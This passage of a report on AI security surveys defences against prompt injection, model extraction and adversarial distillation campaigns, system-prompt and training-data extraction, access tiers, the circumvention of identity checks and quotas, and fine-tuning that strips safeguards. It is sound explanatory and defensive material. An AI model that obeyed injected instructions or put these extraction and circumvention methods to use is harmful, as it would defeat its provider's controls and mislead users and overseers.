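A stricter design, called CaMeL, takes that decision away from the model. One model sees only the user's request and plans the steps. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools, and ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) found that a CaMeL agent completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The design is least suited to jobs where the agent must read a document before it can know what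 to do.

The most familiar safeguard is human confirmation, where the agent stops before a risky action, such as a payment, and asks the user to approve it. This slows the work, and people who see many requests may start approving them without reading them. Users also have trouble checking what an agent has already done, because its logs are long and complicated. In 2025 Anthropic reported that confining its coding agent to approved folders and websites had cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. Anthropic's coding product now uses a classifier by default to block dangerous actions.

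The case for relying on detection has become stronger. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's protections in place. But defences that do well in their developers' tests have often failed later. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

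Even a defense that rarely fails may not be enough when attempts take little effort. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Those who expect detection always to miss some attacks therefore prefer designs that limit the harm a hijacked agent can do. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such designs in addition to training, because the attacks that beat the strongest model in their contest also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models.

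Limiting an agent's actions does not protect the content of its answers. An agent that can only summarise documents cannot send them to a stranger, but a sentence that an attacker planted in a document could still make its summary wrong.

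## What can outsiders copy from a model by querying it?

Each answer a model gives reveals a little about it, so outsiders can use queries to learn things that the developer or operator has kept private. This is called model extraction. Some attackers want to copy the model's abilities, usually to build a competing product. Others want its parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Attackers may also want hidden text, either passages memorised from the training data or the instructions that an operator places before each conversation. In all these cases, the attacker sends requests as a customer would, without breaking into the servers that hold the weights.

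### Parameters

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied small models that ran on commercial prediction services from Amazon and BigML. Some were logistic regressions, a simple kind of model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a total, z, and reports the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Anyone who sees p can calculate z = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with 20 inputs has 21 unknowns, so 21 suitably varied queries are enough to find them all.

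Tramèr and colleagues copied a model for recognising handwritten digits from Amazon's service in 70 seconds, using 650 queries. Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction at the time, so the copy cost about seven cents. They found that withholding the probability and reporting only the predicted digit made extraction take many more queries but did not prevent it.

Language models are much larger, but one part of them has a similar weakness. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. This layer turns a list of numbers from earlier layers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the list has only 1,024 numbers for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. The scores can therefore vary in only that many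 independent ways, so an attacker who collects enough scores can work out the length of the list and then the layer itself, up to a change of coordinates.

Carlini and colleagues also found the length of this list for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used model, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI's fix stopped customers from combining two features that the attack relied on.

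Nobody can run a language model from its final layer alone. Researchers have recovered every parameter of some much smaller networks, including a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted in 2020 using about three million queries. A leading language model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and its API usually returns text instead of precise numbers. A competitor who wants something equally useful can much more easily train a different model to behave like it.

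### Performing as well or answering alike

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways to measure a copied model. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. Suppose a model and its copy each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If they never miss the same question, they disagree on 200 of them. The copy is as accurate as the original, but its fidelity is only 80%.

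A business that wants a cheaper product needs accuracy and has no reason to reproduce the original's mistakes. Fidelity matters more to someone who plans to attack the original, because an input that fools a faithful copy will probably fool the original too. The attacker can then practise on the copy, where the provider can't see or limit the attempts. The distillation campaigns of 2025 and 2026 were aimed at accuracy, and their success would not give anyone a replica of Claude or GPT.

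### Memorised text and hidden instructions

Language models memorise some of their training data, particularly text that appears in it many times. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, some with people's contact details. ChatGPT had seemed to output little of its training data in ordinary use, so its training as an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it. OpenAI blocked the researchers' method.

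Later models can also reproduce text from their training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), got 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They got 76.8% of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without a jailbreak, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A famous book is an easy case because so many copies and quotations are online. A private email that appeared once in the training data would be much harder to recover, and an attacker who did not already have the text would struggle to tell a real passage from an invented one. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training, and they can filter a model's output to stop long passages that match known text.

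Hidden instructions are easier to extract because they are part of the input for every request. In February 2023, the day after Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot, a student, Kevin Liu, got it to display its hidden instructions, which included its internal codename, Sydney. Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were genuine. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito later tested 11 language models in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* and found that simple requests often revealed such instructions, even when the operator had tried to protect them.

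The leak matters most when an operator has put something valuable in the instructions. In 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had tricked OpenEvidence's product into revealing trade secrets in its instructions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit, advises operators to assume that users will see the instructions and to keep passwords and access rules out of them. Anthropic publishes the instructions for its Claude apps.

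### How a student model learns from a teacher

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their student learned from all the teacher's probabilities, not only from its top answer. For an image of a handwritten 7, a teacher might give 90% to "7", 8% to "1" and 2% to "9". The student can learn from the smaller figures that this 7 looks somewhat like a 1, which it could not learn from the label "7" alone.

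An outsider who queries a language model usually gets only its text, but can use that text to train another model to imitate it. The outsider collects many requests with the answers from the original model (the teacher) and trains the new model (the student) to predict each answer one token at a time. At each step, the student assigns a probability p to the token the teacher wrote, and its loss is −ln p. The loss is 2.3 if that probability is 10% and 0.22 if it is 80%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total loss, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written, including on new requests that resemble the old ones.

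The student model still has to be capable before this training begins, and its developer needs chips to train it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and partly on the computing power available for training.

Developers routinely use distillation, most often to make a small, cheap model from a large one of their own. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widely used in the later stages of training that year's leading models. The disputed cases are what OpenAI and others call adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission.

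### What reasoning traces add

A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its final answer. If a student is learning multiplication from a teacher, the final answer to 17 × 24 gives it only the number 408. A trace that calculates 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them, also shows a method that the student can use on other numbers. On a hard problem, the trace may run to thousands of tokens and include mistakes that the teacher corrected.

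Reasoning is also among the most expensive abilities to develop, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* points out. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it showed how much of that expense a student model can avoid. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on about 800,000 examples, most of which included R1's reasoning. The student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without a teacher, scored 47.0%.

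DeepSeek owned the teacher model in that experiment and could see its full output. But providers of closed models now commonly hide the full reasoning trace and show users a summary. Google probably started hiding Gemini's traces because it feared distillation, according to the newsletter Interconnects.

OpenAI has compared student models trained on exact reasoning traces with those trained on high-level summaries, in programming and defensive security work. The students trained on exact traces did better, even after a little further training by trial and error, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, presents protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety.

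Other research suggests that a student model can still learn a lot when the teacher's reasoning trace is hidden. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained small models only on what a closed model's customers can see. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the teacher, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. In a separate experiment with an open-weight teacher, the same student reached 18% on AppWorld when it learned from the teacher's actions alone, and 35% when it also had short summaries of the teacher's reasoning.

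These findings are compatible with OpenAI's. Reasoning helps a student model learn, and a summary keeps some of that benefit. However, a model that starts at 7% has far more to learn than a leading developer's model, so these gains are a poor guide to how much a strong student would gain from the same material.

Hiding traces also harms honest customers. O'Shei argues that people pay for the tokens in a trace and need to see them, because a trace often shows the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

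### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The public dispute began in January 2025, when R1 drew worldwide attention and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with Microsoft to identify such attempts and close the accounts involved, but declined to give details of its evidence against DeepSeek.

The accusations became much more specific in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three Chinese developers and accused them of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers.

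| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Anthropic's stated grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies on politically sensitive subjects that would satisfy censors | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
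| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%. The average account made roughly 700 exchanges, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns because the accounts together sent huge numbers of very similar requests, aimed at a few abilities that are useful for training.

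Besides collecting Claude's answers to imitate, DeepSeek had it grade answers against set criteria, which provides the rewards for training by trial and error. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic detected it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Data collected by querying a model can be cheap. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges had produced 2,000 tokens, the answers would have cost about $390,000 at the $15 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for output from its mid-priced models in 2025. The 2,000-token figure is an assumption, and the requests would have added to the bill, but a company that trains large models could easily afford several times as much.

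Other developers reported similar activity around the same time. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini and called it intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, Computer Weekly reported. OpenAI also alleged to a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security.

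In July 2026, OpenAI faced a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the activity started at a low level on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI says the attackers got the model to reproduce reasoning that should have stayed hidden, but did not break the company's encryption or reach stored conversations. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw and says other companies' models have it too.

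### How good is the evidence?

American security agencies made the broadest accusation on September 8, 2026. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named the three companies in Anthropic's account, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

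Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. NSA, CISA and FBI state that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out on September 29, 2025, too late for that period. It also includes Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, which might count as mid-2025 on a loose reading.

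The mismatch with DeepSeek's own releases is larger. DeepSeek published the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the earliest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, wasn't released until February 2025. Only the GPT-4-generation models on the list were old enough to have helped train the original R1.

The agencies were most likely counting later versions too. DeepSeek kept updating V3 throughout 2025, so it could have used Sonnet 4.5 for an update late in the year, in which case only the period would be wrong, not the list. The error does not refute the accusation, but it means the list is not evidence of how DeepSeek built the R1 that drew so much attention in January 2025, which is the model most people have in mind.

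The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Anyone can download it and collect its outputs without a fraudulent account, so its inclusion suggests the agencies did not carefully separate forbidden distillation from ordinary distillation. The agencies also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for internal software work. This may well have broken Anthropic's terms, but using a model to write software is different from training another model on its answers.

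Anthropic has given the fullest public explanation of how it identified the companies. It cites IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. These are sensible grounds, and metadata that leads to a named researcher would be strong evidence. However, Anthropic has described this material but not published the records, so outsiders can't check the match or look for innocent explanations. Resellers make this harder because they mix many customers' traffic.

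OpenAI has disclosed even less about the July activity. It says people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of it, and that it does not know whether the rest was connected. It gave no technical evidence and told Johnson that it would not share more "for security reasons". A company that explains how it recognised an attacker does help the next one to hide, but this secrecy means the public has to rely on the word of companies that compete with those they accuse.

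China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American advisory the day after its release. The ministry said that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies had themselves called distillation a legitimate research technique, but objected to the scale, the disguised access and the breach of terms.

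DeepSeek gave a more specific answer about R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on the model along with the referees' questions. The company said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It added that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have learned from them indirectly. This explanation is plausible for any model trained on the web after 2022, but it does not address Anthropic's later evidence about Claude.

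### Theft, breach of contract or competition

The developers' strongest complaint is breach of contract. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic also refuses customers in China. If Anthropic's allegations are accurate, the three companies used false accounts to break both rules. But a contract is hard to enforce when the other party signed up under a false name, through a reseller, in a country whose government takes its side.

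Distillation is harder to call theft, because the developer still has its model and the customer paid for the answers. Copyright offers little help in the United States, where the Copyright Office's position is that text generated entirely by a machine has no copyright. Trade secret law is more promising. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people learn a secret by reverse engineering, which roughly describes studying a product's answers, but it treats misrepresentation as an improper means. A developer could argue that using false accounts is misrepresentation. Its case would probably be stronger for hidden reasoning traces, which it deliberately withheld, than for answers it sold to anyone with an account.

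Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argues in *The Distillation Panic* (2026) that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a standard training technique with abuses such as jailbreaking and false identities. He also worries that the resulting laws would hurt American companies that build on Chinese models. In an August 2026 legal commentary, LawAI accepts that distillation is valuable for open models but says that some Chinese developers appear to have gone well beyond ordinary practice. The two positions are close on this last point, since Lambert also treats jailbreaking and false identities as abuse.

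The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Willison, 2026), makes a more radical proposal. He wants the United States to declare that collecting data to train models is fair use and to ban contract terms that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. Thompson considers distillation nearly impossible to stop. His proposal also addresses what Willison calls the hypocrisy of developers who trained on other people's work without a licence and now want to stop others from training on theirs.

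The charge of hypocrisy is a reasonable objection to the claim that learning from someone's output is theft. It is a weaker objection to complaints about fake accounts, because a developer can consistently believe that training on public text is fair and that lying to obtain a service is not. The main argument against Thompson's proposal is that if competitors could copy a new ability within weeks of its release, developers would have less reason to spend money on creating it, or would keep their best models to themselves.

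Anthropic also makes a safety argument that doesn't depend on who owns the answers. A company that copies Claude's abilities is unlikely to copy its safeguards, partly because some of them, such as the classifiers that block requests, are separate from the model. If the company then publishes the student's weights, nobody can withdraw the model. The same would be true of an equally capable open model trained without a teacher, so the argument applies to releasing dangerous abilities as much as to distillation.

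### How much of a rival's progress does it explain?

NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Scale alone can't show whether this is true, because the number of tokens is a poor measure of their importance. A few billion tokens from American models are a tiny amount compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used in the first, general stage of training V3. But a small amount of good data can have a large effect later in training, as the 800,000 examples from R1 did for Qwen.

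The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data the company took from others. The figure is incomplete, as DeepSeek said when publishing it. It covers only V3's final training, not the earlier research or experiments, and it can't show how much DeepSeek saved through distillation.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that distillation has a more limited role, mostly giving a model a starting point. It says the large improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The researcher has first-hand knowledge but also a reason to defend distillation, because Zyphra does it too. The paper's explanation is that paying human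 experts for the same data is slower and far more expensive. A teacher model can also contribute to reinforcement learning by inventing problems and grading answers, and Anthropic says the Chinese developers had Claude do both.

The quality of distilled models is also disputed. A White House memorandum of April 2026 accepted that they can look comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but said they do not match its full performance. In the memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called them "fragile foundations", as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that distilled models no longer consistently fall short, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. If a distilled model (the student) can surpass its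 teacher at something, its developer must have added something, such as better data, more reinforcement learning or training on the outputs of several teachers.

Chinese developers may also need American models as teachers less than before. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) points out that the best open-weight models are now good teachers, so a developer can distil without using the Claude or GPT APIs. According to the newsletter Interconnected, losing all access to American models would probably be a temporary setback for some Chinese developers. It would hurt independent companies most, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

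CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, sees a more lasting advantage. It argues that distillation helps China remain a fast follower, a competitor that quickly catches up with the leader. The two views can be reconciled, because a student model learns what its teacher can already do. Distillation could therefore shorten the gap behind each new American model without ever closing it.

Estimates of how much this copying matters also have political uses. Anthropic, which supports American limits on the export of advanced chips, argues that Chinese developers' progress does not prove that the limits have failed, because much of it depends on American models. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the White House memorandum as an attempt to keep access to advanced AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests. Either interpretation could be right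 about the motives but wrong about how much copying matters.

Measuring that size would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, and none of the accused companies has published such a comparison. A rougher test may soon be possible, because Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by about 90% to 99%. If other American developers achieve similar cuts and distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, the Chinese companies' next models should fall noticeably further behind. If those models keep pace, the companies have either found another model to distill from or needed distillation less than the agencies believed.

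## Who gets access to a model, and what does each kind of access expose?

Anthropic offers one model under two names. Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit risky work in hacking and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the second offering, which uses the same underlying model but is open only to organisations the company has vetted. The terms of access, as well as the weights, therefore determine what an outsider can do. Developers choose from roughly six access arrangements.

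| Who has access | What they can see and change | Attacks this makes possible | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Outsiders see nothing; some staff can read or alter the weights | Theft or sabotage by an insider or intruder | Yes, but not copies already taken |
| Invited partners | Answers, often with fewer safeguards | Misuse by a partner's staff, or by someone using their login | Yes |
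| Verified professionals | Answers, with safeguards relaxed for approved work | Misuse under a false identity or through a stolen account | Yes |
| The public, through an app or API | Answers, with the usual safeguards | Jailbreaks, copying through queries, overload | Yes, for one account or for everyone |
| Customers who fine-tune | Answers, and the behaviour of their own copy | Weakening that copy's safeguards | Yes, by deleting the copy |
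| Anyone, with open weights | The weights themselves, which they can alter freely | Removing safeguards, misuse that nobody monitors | No |

Indirect prompt injection can affect any agent that reads outside material, including one that only the developer's staff use, so it doesn't belong to any one row.

Some models stay in the first row for a while because of what they can do. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still testing. OpenAI delayed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), though it has since released models with the Astra name.

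### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) set out the idea behind these arrangements in *Structured Access*. The debate at the time was mostly about which information on a model to publish. Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool, which a developer can let people use without giving them enough information to copy or alter it.

Publishing only some of the information about a model works poorly, because no partial release permits only the good uses. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. This made the model unusable until someone found substitute code online, after which they could use it without restriction. Recipients can also share the information they receive, and the developer can't take it back.

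Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illness could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want a diagnosis tool. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around those rules by retraining the model or building their own version.

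Shevlane expected both kinds of control to work much better on the developer's servers than on a user's computer. A developer that hosts the model can monitor its use, set quotas, offer customers different tiers of access and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. OpenAI already did some of this with GPT-3, an early language model, by sorting proposed uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case.

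### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a recent example of access by invitation. When it began in April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic wanted them to repair important software before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

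By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

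Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, so the restriction could only delay wider access to such models. The delay lasted less than six months. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Anthropic later said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the safeguards evidently existed in some form on June 2.

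A handful of people in a private Discord chat got into Anthropic's invitation-only model, Mythos Preview, on the day it was announced, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was hosted, partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a training-data supplier. They reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but they still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic found no evidence that the intrusion had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

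The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still block them. Hosted access gives a developer this advantage, but only if the developer notices those users.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, considered a leak nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The risk grows with the number of people, as it does with repeated injection attempts. If one person in a thousand would share a login, a group of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one who would. Lindner also concluded that China must already have had the model. That is a guess, because access by a group with a contractor's help is weak evidence of what a foreign state managed to do.

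### Verified professionals

Developers can't invite every company that has a security team, so they have also opened programmes to applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Main checks | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID for individuals, registration details for organisations, account security | No default limit |
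| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, and building tools for them | Organisations | The above, plus proof of professional testing work, staff background checks and company-controlled devices | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government | Up to 25 |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data for monitoring, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. It prefers evidence it can look up for itself, such as a public register of accredited testing firms. However, it asks organisations to attest that they have the security controls, so it depends on applicants to report these accurately.

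OpenAI's equivalent began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later gained further tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It is now part of a programme named Daybreak, which OpenAI said in September served thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations. Applicants must supply identification and explain their professional use. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that these measures will not prevent all misuse.

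Daybreak's two tiers give customers very different amounts of help with hacking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced hacking requests, of the kind that both professional testers and criminals make. OpenAI's general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, offers the same model without the external safeguards that screen requests, and in that form it completed 2.0%. The upper tier, Daybreak Red, offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specially trained model that completed 95.0%.

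Removing the external safeguards made almost no difference on this test, so nearly all the refusals must have come from the model's own training. A stolen Red account would therefore be worth far more to a criminal than a stolen Blue one. Since September, OpenAI has required every individual member to sign in with a hardware security key, a small device that a thief can't copy from a distance.

Developers can also give customers a model's results without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos scans a customer's code and returns only a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask for an attack. An attacker could still use a description of an unrepaired flaw, so the design is safest when customers can scan only software they own.

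### Getting round identity checks, regional limits and quotas

Developers mostly rely on lighter controls for the general public. They may check a customer's identity or payment details, refuse service in some countries and cap how much each account can use. Anthropic, for example, refuses to sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

Resellers weaken all three. A reseller opens accounts in places where the developer does business and passes on requests from customers who could not sign up themselves. The developer sees the reseller's details instead of the customers'. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

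Spreading requests across many accounts weakens quotas most, because they apply to each account. If a provider allows 500 requests a day, a reseller with 20,000 accounts can send ten million. Cutting the limit to 50 would still allow the reseller a million requests a day, while an honest programmer might use up 50 in a morning.

Stricter identity checks make each false account more expensive, but they also turn away some legitimate customers, and criminals may switch to whichever route is easiest. Anthropic said in February that fraudsters most often exploited its arrangements for education, start-ups and security research, and it tightened verification for all three. Security research was on that list because impostors have a reason to join any programme that offers more to a trusted group.

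Attackers who use stolen accounts bypass the access checks altogether. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case in which hackers used a leaked administrator key to subscribe to AI models through someone else's Amazon cloud account. Anthropic's verification programme limits this risk by requiring members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 its Defense tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. Once an impostor has access, the developer has to detect them from their activity.

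### Government control of access

Governments can also decide who uses a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and the company announced the shutdown the same day.

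Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. It replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government lifted the order at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity and cooperate on security protocols. The order could work only because the models were on servers that Anthropic controlled.

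China's draft export rules of October 2026 would cover deploying a model overseas if it contains restricted technology, but not access through an API (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft could restrict exports of models with two trillion parameters or more, and would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data (Chan, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, 2026). A foreign company could therefore keep sending requests to a large model hosted in China, while the developer might need permission to install the same model on a server in Singapore.

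This is close to Shevlane's distinction between using a tool and holding the information needed to recreate it. The American order did not make that distinction, since it treated a foreigner's queries as something to control. The Chinese approach is easier to enforce because moving a model is a single event, while queries number in the millions. However, it does not address misuse or distillation through the API.

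### Fine-tuning services

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews research on how fine-tuning affects a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues found that training on a few harmful examples weakened a model's refusals, and that even harmless data could do so. Zhan and colleagues used a closed model's fine-tuning service to remove its protections.

The result with harmless data means that a customer can weaken the safeguards by accident, so a developer needs to test the finished copy as well as inspect the uploaded examples. The developer can do this because the copy stays on its servers, where it can also refuse to run the copy or delete it. Shevlane suggested such an arrangement in 2022, with the developer vetting each change a customer proposed.

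### What happens to safeguards when weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how it is run, so anyone running it can leave out the filters that check requests and answers. Refusals trained into the model are a little harder to remove, but Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model*. Attackers may also be able to practise on an open model, as on an extracted copy, before attacking a similar closed one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

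Researchers have therefore tried to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, as well as the model's tendency to share it. One method, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning often hides the knowledge instead, and researchers have restored it with as few as ten further training examples on unrelated subjects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the most resistant methods withstand at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, which is a small amount of training.

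Filtering looked more promising, because a model never learns material about biological hazards if the developer removes it before pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites a 2025 experiment in which filtering made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the material later than methods applied after pretraining did.

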